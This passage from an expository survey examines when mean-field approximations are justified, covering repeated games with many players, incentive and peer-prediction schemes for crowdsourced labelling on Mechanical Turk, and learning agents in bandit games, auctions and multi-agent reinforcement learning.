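Noise can make agents negligible even when others observe each of them separately. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies one large player, such as a government, who faces many small ones and sees a noisy record of each. It proves that as the number of small players grows, the equilibria approach those of the continuum game if the number of the large player's possible actions stays bounded. A government with a file on each of a million taxpayers but only two possible tax rates can't make its choice depend noticeably on most of the files. If it can send each taxpayer a separate bill, it has at least 2^1,000,000 possible actions, and the theorem no longer applies.

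Kalai and Shmaya (2018), in *Large strategic dynamic interactions*, assume that players in a large finite group reason as if they were in a continuum, and then bound the gap between these players' beliefs and what actually happens. This makes large dynamic games much easier to analyse, but it assumes, without explaining why, that players ignore their own visibility.

### How much the group learns about each member

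Most of these results assume that players' patience stays fixed as the group grows. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows how group size, patience and information have to change together for cooperation to survive.

Sugaya and Wolitzky first consider a group that sees one public bit each round, which is 0 if everyone cooperated and 1 if anyone didn't. Without noise, this bit is enough to sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because a single defection changes it when everyone else cooperates. For the farmers, δ again needs to be only 0.4. If each farmer is accidentally absent 5% of the time, the bit becomes almost useless. Even when 100 farmers all mean to help, every one of them turns up in only 0.6% of seasons, so one farmer's decision hardly ever changes the bit. A bit showing whether more than 5% of farmers were absent might work better, but one farmer's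 influence on it still falls in proportion to 1/√N. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, for a given δ, the number of bits needed to sustain cooperation grows in proportion to N.

As in their work on group bonuses, they measure information by its channel capacity, C. Each member has an individual outcome, such as whether she turned up, and the group sees a signal that depends on all the outcomes. Channel capacity is the most the signal can reduce uncertainty about those outcomes on average, across all the ways the members might behave. Per-capita channel capacity is C divided by the number of members, N. A yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit, so with 10,000 members the per-capita capacity is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit.

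In their first result, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation is impossible when

(1 − δ)N/C

is large. The discount rate, 1 − δ, is then large compared with the information available per member. The table gives this ratio for 10,000 people with δ = 0.99. Sugaya and Wolitzky use natural logarithms, so one bit counts as 0.69.

| What the group sees each round | Capacity, at most | (1 − δ)N/C, at least |
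|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no signal | 1 bit | 144 |
| A price with 1,000 possible values | 10 bits | 14 |
| Whether each member cooperated, for a random 1% | 100 bits | 1.4 |
| Whether each member cooperated, for everyone | 10,000 bits | 0.014 |

In the first two rows, the ratio doubles when the group doubles, because the signal stays the same size. In the last two, the ratio doesn't change, because the signal grows with the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky give ratings on eBay and Airbnb as examples of information that grows with the number of members.

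The proof has three steps. If a member's action strongly affects the signal, the signal must carry a lot of information about her outcome. When the noise is independent across members, the amounts of information about each of them add up to at most C, so the average member has little influence if C/N is small. Finally, a bound from the pair's earlier work on repeated games turns small influence into weak incentives. If every individual outcome has a probability of at least π whatever the member does, and payoffs vary by at most u, the average amount that members could gain in a single round by changing their actions is at most

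u · [√2(1 − 2π)/π] · √(δC/((1 − δ)N)).

For the farmers, π is 0.05 and u is about 1.26. If δ is 0.999 and they see one yes-or-no signal a season, the formula rules out full cooperation in groups of more than about 5.5 million. The simpler season-by-season argument would rule it out only above 21 million. If the farmers were ten times as patient, the first limit would rise tenfold and the second a hundredfold. The formula's constants are loose, and for less patient farmers the season-by-season argument gives a lower limit.

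The formula limits only the average gain, so a few members may still have strong incentives. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of a seller who chooses high or low quality for its buyers. Only the seller is tempted to cheat, so one public bit about quality is enough to sustain high quality. With accidents 5% of the time, this works whenever δ is at least 0.54, however many buyers there are.

The noise must also be independent across members. If a common shock causes everyone's accidents, the amounts of information about individual members can total more than C, and the version of the bound that still holds doesn't tighten as N grows.

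In their second result, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random audits can sustain cooperation when

(1 − δ)N · log N/C

tends to zero. In each round, every member has the same independent chance of an audit that makes her outcome public. If that chance stays fixed, C grows in proportion to N, and only log N makes cooperation harder in a larger group. Going from 1,000 members to a million doubles log N, so halving the discount rate is enough to compensate. With a single yes-or-no signal, the first result implies that the discount rate would have to fall about a thousandfold. Apart from the factor of log N, the two results match, so no other kind of monitoring with the same capacity can do much better than random audits.

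The extra factor comes from Sugaya and Wolitzky's strategies, which divide time into long blocks and keep a running score for each member, based only on her own audits. Her score determines how well the others treat her in the next block. If any score becomes extreme, that member's incentives fail and everyone's behaviour in the block has to change. With N scores, the chance that at least one becomes extreme can be up to N times the chance for a single score. The single-score chance falls exponentially as patience and audit frequency rise, so the farmers need only enough extra patience to offset log N.

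### Punishing everyone or only one member

The farmers' original threat was to stop cleaning the canal, which would punish everyone. Sugaya and Wolitzky's third result covers equilibria in which all members' future payoffs rise and fall together, or in which the members form two groups whose payoffs move in opposite directions. In these equilibria, cooperation is impossible unless 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large relative to N, even if everyone can see every individual outcome.

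The difficulty resembles the one with group bonuses. In a symmetric group, the best collective scheme punishes everyone when the number of good outcomes falls below a threshold. Let z be the threshold's distance from the expected number in standard deviations, and let φ and Φ be the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution. With independent accidents at rate π, the group fails the test with probability about Φ(z), while one member's outcome decides the result with probability about

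φ(z)/√(π(1 − π)N).

This probability is large enough relative to the probability of failure only if the threshold's distance below the expected number, in standard deviations, grows at least in proportion to √N. A large group then fails so rarely that only an enormous punishment has any effect.

Each farmer gains 0.54 a season from full cooperation, compared with everyone intending to stay at home. Cooperation is worthwhile only if the expected punishment is smaller than this gain. The table shows roughly the smallest collective punishment that meets this condition and still makes each farmer willing to help. It also shows the fine needed if the group instead audits each farmer with probability 1% and fines only those it finds absent. Both columns ignore the farmer's own 1/N share of the benefit from helping.

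| Farmers | Collective punishment, per farmer | Fine for a farmer found absent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 140,000 | 40 |
| 10,000 | More than 10⁴⁸ | 40 |

In the smallest group, the collective punishment is milder than the fine, and the group needs no audits. In the larger groups, collective punishment isn't feasible. The fine stays at 40 because a farmer's chance of an audit doesn't depend on group size. An honest farmer pays only 0.02 a season on average, since she is accidentally absent in 5% of seasons and audited in 1% of those.

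### Individual records and the maple syrup cartel

Quebec's maple syrup federation is a government-approved cartel that accounts for over 90% of Canadian output. An average producer has almost no effect on the price. If she took the price as given and nobody checked on her, she would sell as much as she profitably could, and so would the others. To stop this, the federation checks its members' sales. It can search the premises of a producer who breaks its rules, and besides losing her syrup, she may face fines, legal action and eventually the loss of her farm. Sugaya and Wolitzky doubt that fear of a price war makes individual producers comply.

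The case fits their theory, but it is weak evidence that large groups can enforce cooperation without outside help, because the federation has legal backing. Sugaya and Wolitzky also cite studies of farmers, fishers and herders who share resources and rely on accurate monitoring and narrowly targeted sanctions. They suggest testing a new prediction of their theory, that targeted sanctions work much better than collective ones in large groups even when the group has little total information.

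An analyst using a mean-field model in a repeated setting therefore has to check what others can learn about each agent and whether they can single her out. If others see only a noisy total, a small influence on the average is enough to justify the model, unless the agents are extremely patient. A small influence is not enough when others keep individual records and can reward or punish one agent at a time. For example, a model of the syrup market that left out the federation's records would overestimate the amount of syrup, even though it treated each producer's effect on the price correctly.

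The analyst can often repair the model by making an agent's record part of her own state, alongside characteristics such as her costs. The producer then takes the average price as given but knows that if she sells outside the rules, she will damage her record and may lose the farm. This works when the consequences depend on her own record and fall mainly on her, as in Sugaya and Wolitzky's audits. If one producer's violation could set off a price war, her action would change the average, and the analyst could no longer treat it as fixed.

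## Arguments for and against treating crowd workers as a mean field

Liu and Chen justify their mean-field assumption by the size of the crowd, but a fuller defence rests on three features of crowdsourcing platforms. The pools are large and keep changing, so one worker has little weight in the average. Requesters can pick peers at random, so over many photographs a worker is matched with roughly a cross-section of the group. Workers also rarely know who else is labelling a photograph, so they can't single one another out for punishment as Quebec's syrup federation does. Karger and colleagues note that in a large enough crowd it makes no difference whether the same worker can turn up twice. A requester who uploads batches of tasks in random order can then treat each new worker as a fresh draw from the same distribution.

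Much of the evidence on these points comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. It opened in 2005 and closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*. The figures below are therefore historical, and the pools of people who now label data for AI companies may be quite different.

### The size of the pool

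Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that Mechanical Turk once had more than 500,000 workers signed up. Far fewer were active. Researchers estimated the number of active workers with a method ecologists use for fish: catch some, mark them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

For *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018) posted a five-cent survey every 15 minutes for 28 months and let each worker answer at most once every 30 days. In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered. In June, 2,828 did, including 593 who had also answered in April. If everyone were equally likely to answer, the pool would contain 2,812 × 2,828/593 ≈ 13,410 people. But the busiest workers are more likely to appear in both months, which makes the pool look smaller than it is. Allowing for this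 raised the estimate to about 178,800 people over the whole period.

*The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues, 2015) applied a similar method to 33,408 participants in experiments at seven laboratories. Difallah and colleagues consider this approach too crude to count all the workers on the platform, because it doesn't properly allow for differences in how active they are. The figures are also for different groups.

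| Group of workers | Estimated size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Active at some point in 28 months | 178,800 | Difallah and colleagues |
| Within reach of seven laboratories in one quarter | 11,800 | Stewart and colleagues |
| Within reach of an average laboratory in one quarter | 7,300 | Stewart and colleagues |
| Available at any one moment | 2,450 | Difallah and colleagues |

For the mean-field approximation, the crude estimate of 13,410 is more useful than the headcount because it estimates the effective number of workers. This number is the inverse of Σw², where w is each worker's share of the answers. Σw² is also the probability that two randomly chosen answers come from the same person. The overlap between April and June measures this probability directly, and its inverse is 13,410. Some workers left between the two months, and correcting for this with Difallah and colleagues' estimate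 of the turnover rate lowers the effective number to about 12,000.

The curve fitted to workers' activity gives a higher effective number, about 42,000. But it implies that each respondent answered 1.7 times on average, when the real figure was 2.1, so it understates how often the busiest workers came back. It also covers everyone who used the platform over 28 months, many of whom were never on it at the same time.

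Because of the 30-day limit, the survey can't show how much more work the busiest people did. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2011 estimate by Fort, Adda and Cohen that a fifth of the workers (3,011 to 8,582 out of 15,059 to 42,912) completed 80% of all tasks. Σw² is smallest if the work was spread equally within the busy fifth and within the rest. It would then be 3.25 divided by the number of workers, so the effective number was at most about 4,600 to 13,200.

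Any of these figures is large enough to make one worker negligible on the platform as a whole. With 4,600 effective workers and a standard deviation of 0.1 in accuracy, chance typically moves average accuracy by only about 0.0015. But one worker can matter on a single job. If 30 people work on it and a fifth of them do 80% of the labelling, the effective number of workers is at most about nine.

The size of the batch a requester posts also affects how many workers she can reach. In a study by Stewart and colleagues, the smallest batches drew on a pool of about 3,400 workers and the largest on about 11,400. Higher pay didn't enlarge the pool. The researchers suggest that the most active workers find new tasks quickly and crowd out the others, so a requester who posts a small batch mostly gets those active workers.

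### Turnover and regular workers

The pool changed quickly. Stewart and colleagues estimated that half the workers a laboratory could reach left within about seven months, while Difallah and colleagues put the half-life at 404 days. CloudResearch's *How Many Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Are There in 2019?* reports that in each of the previous three years, more than half of the American workers who took tasks through the company's software were new to the platform. CloudResearch had a commercial interest in showing that many workers were new, but the independent estimates also indicate high turnover.

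A platform with high turnover can still have a stable core of workers. Kauffman relied on the platform as a full-time job and describes many others who did the same. In the laboratory data, 36% of workers had taken part in experiments at more than one of the seven laboratories. Karger and colleagues assume that a requester may never see the same worker again, which describes the typical account reasonably well but is a poor description of the people who do most of the work.

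Turnover also limits how long an estimate of the average stays useful. At the faster turnover rate, only 30% of the original workers remain after a year, compared with 53% at the slower rate. Last year's average may therefore be outdated even if a requester can ignore any one worker's effect on it.

### Three labels per photograph

Only a small fraction of the worker pool labels any one photograph. *On Cost-Effective Incentive Mechanisms in Microtask Crowdsourcing* (Gao, Chen and Liu, 2013) cites earlier reports that using more than ten workers per task costs about as much as doing the work in-house, and that using more than three is financially impractical for large jobs. In the paper's own model of majority voting, three is the cheapest number of workers that works, and adding more raises the cost without improving the labels.

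This alone doesn't undermine Liu and Chen's assumption. Suppose a worker labels 100 photographs, and for each one the requester randomly draws two other workers from a pool of 1,000. The worker is compared with nearly 200 different people, whose average accuracy is usually close to the pool's. Her expected matching rate depends on the size of the pool, even though each photograph has only three labels.

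The decision about a single photograph depends on its three labels. If each worker is right 80% of the time, any two of them disagree on 32% of photographs, and the third then decides the outcome. The vote is two to one on 48% of photographs.

The small number of workers also matters if the requester pays for agreement with the majority rather than with one random peer. Suppose the earlier worker, whose effort raises her accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9, has peers who are right 80% of the time, and the bonus is one dollar. In a very large group the majority is almost always right, so her effort is worth 30 cents. With 11 workers it is worth 29 cents, but with three it is worth only 18, because two mistaken peers are enough to outvote her. If effort costs her 20 cents, an analyst who assumed a large crowd would wrongly expect her to try in the group of three. Gao and colleagues find that the necessary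 reward doesn't depend on the number of workers, but only because they consider an equilibrium in which everyone else is always right.

### Two groups instead of a large crowd

Liu and Chen's design stops a worker from slacking to raise her future bonus, because the requester sets each group's bonus using only test results from the other group. It works in any pool of at least four workers. Without it, one worker in a pool of 1,000 would appear in only 0.2% of the randomly chosen pairs that the requester compares, but one in a pool of ten would appear in 20%.

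The requester also fixes the schedule of tests in advance, so a worker can't trigger more tests by behaving oddly. If the other workers respond only to the current bonus, a worker's actions now don't affect the bonus she will face later.

The design isolates only the size of the bonus, since whether a worker earns it still depends on a peer from her own group. If she has a second account, it has a slightly better than even chance of landing in the other group, where its poor work could raise the bonus for her first account.

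Workers might also agree to hold back effort unless the bonus is higher than it needs to be. Liu and Chen show that this agreement isn't an equilibrium, because a worker who happens to find a photograph easy gains by breaking the agreement. Their argument applies only when the workers are separate people, since one person with fifty accounts has no such incentive.

### Collusion and second accounts

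In a simpler form of collusion, everybody answers yes to everything. Liu and Chen's payment rule, taken from Dasgupta and Ghosh, deals with this by subtracting a penalty for agreement on unrelated photographs. Workers who always say yes always agree on the photograph being scored, but they also incur the maximum penalty, so their score is zero.

Liu and Chen describe how workers can evade the penalty by answering yes to odd-numbered photographs and no to even-numbered ones. The workers then always agree, though each says yes only half the time. They score ½, as high as two perfect workers would when the correct answer is yes for half the photographs. To prevent this, the requester can shuffle the numbering for each worker and assign photographs at random.

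Karger and colleagues note that workers on Mechanical Turk usually chose their own tasks rather than receiving them at random. The site stopped an account from doing the same task twice, but they consider it impossible to stop a worker from starting again with a new account. A person with two accounts who can choose her photographs can supply two of the three labels on each one and decide every vote. If the requester instead assigns photographs at random in a pool of 1,000, her second account gets the same photograph as the first only 0.2% of the time.

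Workers can share information without knowing one another. Karger and colleagues mention a browser extension for rating requesters and a forum where workers discussed the platform. Requesters sometimes test workers with gold tasks, which are tasks whose answers the requesters already know. According to *Deep Bayesian Trust* (Goel and Faltings, 2018), gold tasks leak easily when requesters reuse them.

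### Workers who use the same language model

Workers who have never communicated can still give identical answers if they all ask the same language model. *Amazon припинить приймати нових клієнтів для Mechanical Turk* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites a 2023 analysis that found that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used large language models for their tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is a poor guide to current use, but it is high enough to show the problem.

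Suppose that 40% of a large crowd copy the answers of one model, which is right 80% of the time. The other workers label the photographs themselves and are also right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two workers who copy always match, while any other pair matches 68% of the time. A requester who assumes that all the workers make independent mistakes would estimate the crowd's accuracy at 84% instead of 80%. The table shows how Liu and Chen's formula would rate individual workers, assuming that the two most accurate kinds are too rare to affect the averages.

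| Worker | True accuracy | Matching rate | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the model | 0.80 | 0.808 | 0.953 |
| Works alone, typical | 0.80 | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| Works alone, careful | 0.90 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Works alone, never wrong | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.941 |

A worker who copies the model earns more than one who is always right, and the requester rates the copier more highly. The penalty for agreement on unrelated photographs doesn't remove this advantage, because it subtracts the same amount from everyone if half the answers are yes. Copying earns more than careful work once more than 19% of workers copy, and more than perfect work once more than 37.5% do.

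None of this depends on the size of the crowd. Replacing the leave-one-out average with the group average is harmless here, and the errors come entirely from assuming that workers make mistakes independently. If a share s of a large crowd gives identical answers, the number of effectively independent labels on one photograph can't exceed 1/s². The range of s in the 2023 analysis puts that limit between five and nine. The example is extreme because workers who use different models or word their questions differently won't always get the same answer. But Rozza and colleagues found that different models share some mistakes.

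### A payment rule that needs a large crowd

Some payment rules rely on a large crowd for their guarantee of honesty. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each worker gives her own answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. She earns one score for an accurate prediction and another, the information score, if her answer turns out to be more common than the workers collectively predicted. For a yes, the information score is

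ln(share of workers who say yes / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. The requester doesn't need to know what the workers believe beforehand, although the theory assumes that they all start with the same beliefs.

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example in which the rule fails. In a version with photographs, each worker independently sees a yes with probability 0.8 for 70% of the photographs and with probability 0.1 for the rest. A worker who sees a yes expects 76% of the others to see one too, while a worker who sees a no expects 34% of the others to see a yes.

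In a large crowd, workers who saw a no lower the average prediction of how common yes answers will be. A worker who saw a yes therefore expects yes to be more common than predicted, so her best response is to report yes. Witkowski and Parkes calculate an information score of 0.191 for telling the truth and −0.243 for lying. But they fix the share of yes answers at its expected value of 76%, although in their model the share is close to either 80% or 10%, depending on the photograph. Averaging the scores over these two cases gives 0.13 and −0.33. Telling the truth still scores higher, but the error shows how easily an analyst can treat an average as fixed when a common shock moves it.

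With three workers, the rule rewards lying. It scores a worker by comparing her with each of the others in turn, leaving both members of the pair out of the averages, so only one real answer remains. The rule adds an invented yes and an invented no to keep the share of yes answers above zero, which makes that share either two-thirds or one-third. The average prediction is the remaining worker's prediction. If that worker saw a yes, she predicted 76%, but the share is 67%, so yes looks less common than predicted.

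Suppose a worker saw a yes and the other two are honest. Her information and prediction scores from both comparisons add up to an expected −0.450 if she tells the truth and 0.298 if she answers no. With these beliefs, she does better by answering yes only if there are at least six workers. The threshold depends on the workers' beliefs, which the requester doesn't know, so the requester can't tell whether the crowd is large enough. Requesters can also afford only about three labels per photograph.

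### The version for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes repaired the rule by removing the averages. To score Ann, the requester takes Bea's prediction and moves it up if Ann answers yes or down if Ann answers no. The size of the move is the distance from Bea's prediction to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Ann's score depends on how well the adjusted prediction fits Cat's answer. A separate score rewards Ann for how well her own prediction fits Cat's answer.

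The requester scores the adjusted prediction, y, against Cat's answer with a quadratic rule. Ann receives 2y − y² if Cat says yes and 1 − y² if Cat says no. Her expected loss equals the squared distance between y and what she would believe if she knew everything relevant, so she wants y to be as close as possible to that belief.

Suppose Ann saw a yes. If Bea saw a no, Bea predicts 0.339, and the adjusted prediction is 0.678 if Ann says yes or 0 if she says no. If Ann had known what Bea saw, she would have put the chance of a yes from Cat at 0.664, which is much closer to 0.678. If Bea saw a yes, Bea predicts 0.764, and the adjusted prediction is 1 if Ann says yes or 0.529 if she says no. Knowing what Bea saw, Ann would have put the chance of a yes from Cat at 0.795, which is closer to 1. In both cases, an honest answer moves Bea's prediction in the right direction. Ann's expected score for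 her answer is 0.79 if she is honest and 0.664 if she lies.

This works for any group of three or more, because Bea's prediction always lies between what Ann would believe after seeing a yes and after seeing a no. The payments are never negative, whereas the original rule can impose unlimited losses on someone who predicts 0% or 100%. Witkowski and Parkes's version handles only yes-or-no questions, but *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extended it to questions with more answers. Both scores assume that the others are honest, and Witkowski and Parkes acknowledge that other equilibria are unavoidable unless the requester has some reports she can trust.

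### Starting from a few known answers

Goel and Faltings use trusted reports to avoid both the need for a large crowd and the extra equilibria. They note that another rule, the logarithmic peer truth serum, guarantees honesty only when infinitely many workers do each task. In their own scheme, the requester gives gold tasks to a small, fixed number of workers, then uses those workers' reports to assess the others.

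If the gold tasks show that Ann is right 90% of the time, and Bea agrees with her on 74% of the photographs they share, then Bea's accuracy p satisfies 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.74, so p is 0.8. The requester can then use Bea's labels to rate Cat. The requester pays each worker according to estimated accuracy, and honest effort is the best strategy whatever the others do, as long as everyone treats all the photographs in a batch alike.

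The scheme depends on the number of shared photographs, not the number of workers. With 50 shared photographs, the standard error of Bea's estimated accuracy is about eight percentage points. The scheme also needs workers' mistakes to be independent given the right answer. If Ann and Bea both copy a model that is right 80% of the time, they always agree, and the same equation gives Bea an impossible accuracy of 133%.

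### Checks before relying on the assumption

A platform can test most of this with records it already has. It should calculate the effective number of workers separately for each job, among the workers whose labels it compares, because figures for the whole site are a poor guide to a job with 30 people. If the result is a few dozen or fewer, the bias from the earlier examples can reach several percentage points in the smallest groups. The platform can then use Bonald and Combes's exact solution or compare workers pair by pair.

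The platform can check whether workers are matched with peers at random by counting the photographs each pair of workers has in common. If 1,000 workers label 100 photographs each, with three labels per photograph, then under random assignment a pair shares 0.2 photographs on average, and the chance that any of the half-million pairs shares six or more is only about 3%. A pair with twenty in common is probably two people who chose to work together, or one person with two accounts.

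Shared mistakes are harder to detect, because the platform needs some photographs with known answers and has to replace them before they leak. If two workers are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on 4% of these photographs. If they copy the same model, both will be wrong on 20%. Difficult photographs also raise the figure above 4%, so the platform could run the photographs through popular models and check whether the workers' mistakes match the models'.

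## Arguments for and against treating learning agents as a mean field

When agents learn, each one adapts to a group average that is changing because the others are adapting too. Even if an agent in a large group correctly believes that she has no effect on the average, she can be wrong to expect it to stay the same.

Suppose 10,000 commuters choose between two roads every morning. Each road takes 20 minutes plus 40 minutes times the share of commuters on it, so an even split gives 40 minutes on both. Everyone knows yesterday's times, and most people take whichever road was faster. If one road was five minutes faster, 73% of commuters take it, and a larger advantage attracts more. If 51% took the northern road yesterday, 46% take it today, and its share over the next three days is 65%, 8% and almost 100%. Yesterday's average is therefore a poor predictor of today's, even though each commuter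 is only a ten-thousandth of the traffic.

The swings die out if people change their habits more slowly. If a random tenth of the commuters reconsider each day, the share on the northern road goes from 51% to 50.5%, and the distance from an even split keeps roughly halving. Guo and Laurière call this damping and give a condition for it to work in a model of this kind. Let k be the difference in travel time between a full road and an empty one, and τ the advantage that attracts 73% of people. Traffic settles down if the share who reconsider each day is below

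2/(1 + k/(2τ)),

which is 40% here.

Damping doesn't help when people want to choose what others choose. Suppose the choice is between two messaging apps instead of the roads, with the same numbers, and each app is more useful the more people have it. Any small lead grows, by about 30% a day at first if a tenth of the users reconsider. Nearly everyone ends up on one app, and which one depends on chance.

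An analyst of learning agents can assume only that no single agent affects the path of the average, or can also assume that the average has settled. The first assumption has good support over a fixed period. Grassi (2026), in *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous–Time Finite State Space Games*, proves it for players who revise their strategies from time to time, and finds in simulations that the gap between a population of n players and its mean-field path shrinks like 1/√n. *Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-time Finite-state Mean Field Games* (2025) gives similar guarantees, but also shows that standard solution concepts for dynamic games lack an evolutionary interpretation. A large population can follow its mean-field path closely even if that path does not lead to one of the usual equilibria.

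### Learning which option pays

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler facing several slot machines, called arms, with unknown odds has to divide her plays between the best one so far and those she knows little about. Gummadi, Johari and Yu (2012), in *Mean field equilibria of multi armed bandit games*, study a version with many players, in which an arm's odds depend on how many others choose it. Wireless devices that share a few channels face this problem if each can detect only whether its own transmission got through.

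Each agent has a type, which affects her chance of success on each arm, and a record of her own successes and failures. She chooses an arm by applying a fixed rule to her record. One common rule picks the arm with the highest plausible success rate, which favours arms she has seldom tried. After each round she stays with probability s. Otherwise she leaves, and a newcomer with a fresh type and an empty record replaces her. In a mean-field equilibrium, the share of agents on each arm is constant, and agents who learn while facing those shares make choices that reproduce them.

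Such an equilibrium exists if the chance of success varies continuously with the share of agents on the arm. Knowing that the population will reach it takes more. Let L be the fastest rate at which the chance of success changes with that share. Maghsudi and Hossain (2016), in *Distributed Cell Association for Energy Harvesting IoT Devices in Dense Small Cell Networks*, state the condition as

s(1 + L) < 1.

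If it holds, there is only one equilibrium, and the population converges to it from any starting point.

One way to derive the condition is to compare two copies of the population that start differently but have the same random draws. Suppose a share d of the agents have different records in the two copies. The share on any arm then differs by at most d, so an agent whose records match gets a different result with probability at most Ld. After one round, at most d + Ld of the agents have different records, and only a fraction s of those stay. The difference therefore dies out if s(1 + L) is below 1.

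The condition is strict for agents who stay long enough to learn much. The table shows how much an arm's success rate may change when the whole population moves onto it.

| Average stay | Largest change in the success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 100 percentage points |
| 5 rounds | 25 points |
| 10 rounds | 11 points |
| 100 rounds | 1 point |

Maghsudi and Hossain apply the model to small battery-free devices that each choose a base station. In a simulation with 1,000 devices and three stations, the learning devices achieved only slightly less throughput than a central controller with access to every device's signal strength. However, the paper's formula implies that the guarantee applies to the simulated network only if the average device leaves after about two transmissions.

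The population often converges even when the condition fails. *Mean Field Analysis of Multi-Armed Bandit Games* (Gummadi, Johari and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations in which this happened when agents hindered one another, as drivers do on a road. When agents benefited from one another's presence, as users of a messaging app do, the condition was closer to the point where convergence stops. The 2012 paper also proves that congestion is enough for a unique equilibrium, as long as agents become more likely to choose an arm when its odds improve.

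Another limitation is that the model assumes the agents' rule rather than deriving it. The 2016 paper calls the outcome a "steady state", and the definition doesn't guarantee that an agent couldn't do better with another rule. The 2012 paper argues that a good rule for an ordinary bandit problem is also approximately optimal here, since the odds are constant in equilibrium. This argument holds once the population has settled, but not while the odds are still changing.

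### Bidders who learn what they are buying

In Iyer, Johari and Sundararajan's *Mean Field Equilibria of Dynamic Auctions with Learning* (2011), agents choose their strategies optimally. The main example is advertisers who bid for clicks on a search page. An advertiser doesn't know at first how often a click leads to a sale, and she finds out only by winning clicks. To plan perfectly, she would have to forecast how every rival learns and reacts. In the mean-field version, she assumes that rivals' bids come from a fixed distribution and tracks only her beliefs about her own sales.

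Suppose a sale is worth $100 to her and she initially considers every sale rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. A click is then worth $50 to her on average. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. In her last auction, she should bid exactly what she expects a click to be worth. If that is v dollars, she gains v²/200 dollars on average, or $12.50 when v is 50.

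In the auction before that, winning also lets her see whether the click leads to a sale. If it does, her estimate rises to $66.67, and if not, it falls to $33.33. Her expected gain in the last auction is then $22.22 or $5.56, which averages $13.89. Winning the earlier auction is therefore worth an extra $1.39, so she should bid $51.39. Iyer and colleagues prove that, however many auctions lie ahead, the best strategy is to bid the current estimate plus the expected benefit of one more observation.

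They also prove that a mean-field equilibrium exists and that, as the market grows, a bidder who follows its strategy loses almost nothing by ignoring her rivals' reactions. This holds even though each auction has a fixed number of bidders, so her bid can easily decide who wins. The proof relies on the bidders in each auction being selected at random from the whole market. If the market is large enough, she almost never meets a rival whom she has already influenced, directly or through other people.

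The population may have to be very large for the mean-field approximation to work. A bidder who takes part in 20 auctions with nine rivals each can expect about 1.5 repeat meetings in a market of 10,000 bidders. In a market of a million, the chance of even one repeat is about 1.5%. Repeat meetings may be harmless, but the proof has to rule them out, along with indirect contacts, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence. It is a poor fit for advertisers who compete for the same few keywords every day.

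Bidders must also leave and be replaced by newcomers, and in some versions of the model they must leave quickly. The appendix to the journal version of *Mean Field Equilibria of Dynamic Auctions with Learning* covers bidders who know that their sale rate takes one of two values. If these are 30% and 70%, the proof that an equilibrium exists works only when the average bidder stays for fewer than about 2.6 auctions. This limit is a sufficient condition, so an equilibrium may well exist when bidders stay longer.

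Iyer and colleagues give a second argument that doesn't depend on the population being large. Google offered advertisers a tool that predicted the results of a bid from past aggregate data on competitors' bids. An advertiser who relies on such a tool already treats her rivals as a fixed distribution, whether or not this is optimal. This may matter more for predicting her behavior than a limit theorem does. Iyer and colleagues also use their model to study minimum prices, which discourage bidders from learning. They calculate that a seller who accounts for this effect can gain up to 15–30% more from setting a minimum price than a seller who ignores it.

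### Mean-field reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. With many agents, the value of one agent's action depends on what all the others do. Twenty agents with five actions each have about 95 trillion joint actions, far too many to learn about one by one.

In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Yang, Luo and colleagues replaced the other agents' actions with their average. They assumed that an agent's value is an average of terms that each involve one neighbour. Each neighbour's action is the neighbours' average plus a deviation. The deviations add up to zero, so their first-order effects cancel, and the remaining error depends on how sharply the values curve and how much the neighbours' actions differ. The average leaves out the learning agent's own action. Yang and colleagues tested the method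 on simulated battles and on the Ising model of a magnet.

Research since then has focused on whether whole populations learn an equilibrium. According to Guo and Laurière, the simplest procedure, in which everyone repeatedly responds to the latest average, often fails to converge, as it did for the commuters. One alternative is fictitious play, in which everyone responds to an average of past behaviour. Another is online mirror descent, which adds up the estimated value of each action over past rounds and gradually shifts towards actions with higher totals. Both are guaranteed to converge in games where crowding makes an option less attractive, given further technical conditions, but not in games in general.

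These procedures usually compute the population's response centrally. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (Yardim, Cayci and He, 2025) instead studies N agents who learn separately, without communicating, from repeated play of a one-period game. One application is Tor, an anonymity network whose two to three million users each choose an entry point and find out only how slow it is. Learners' strategies tend to diverge when they see different random results, so each learner's objective includes a small penalty for concentrating on a few actions. The penalty keeps their strategies close together but introduces a small bias.

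With payoffs that satisfy a crowding condition, an agent who sees only her own payoff can gain, after T rounds, at most about a constant times

N^(3/4)/√T + 1/N^(1/4)

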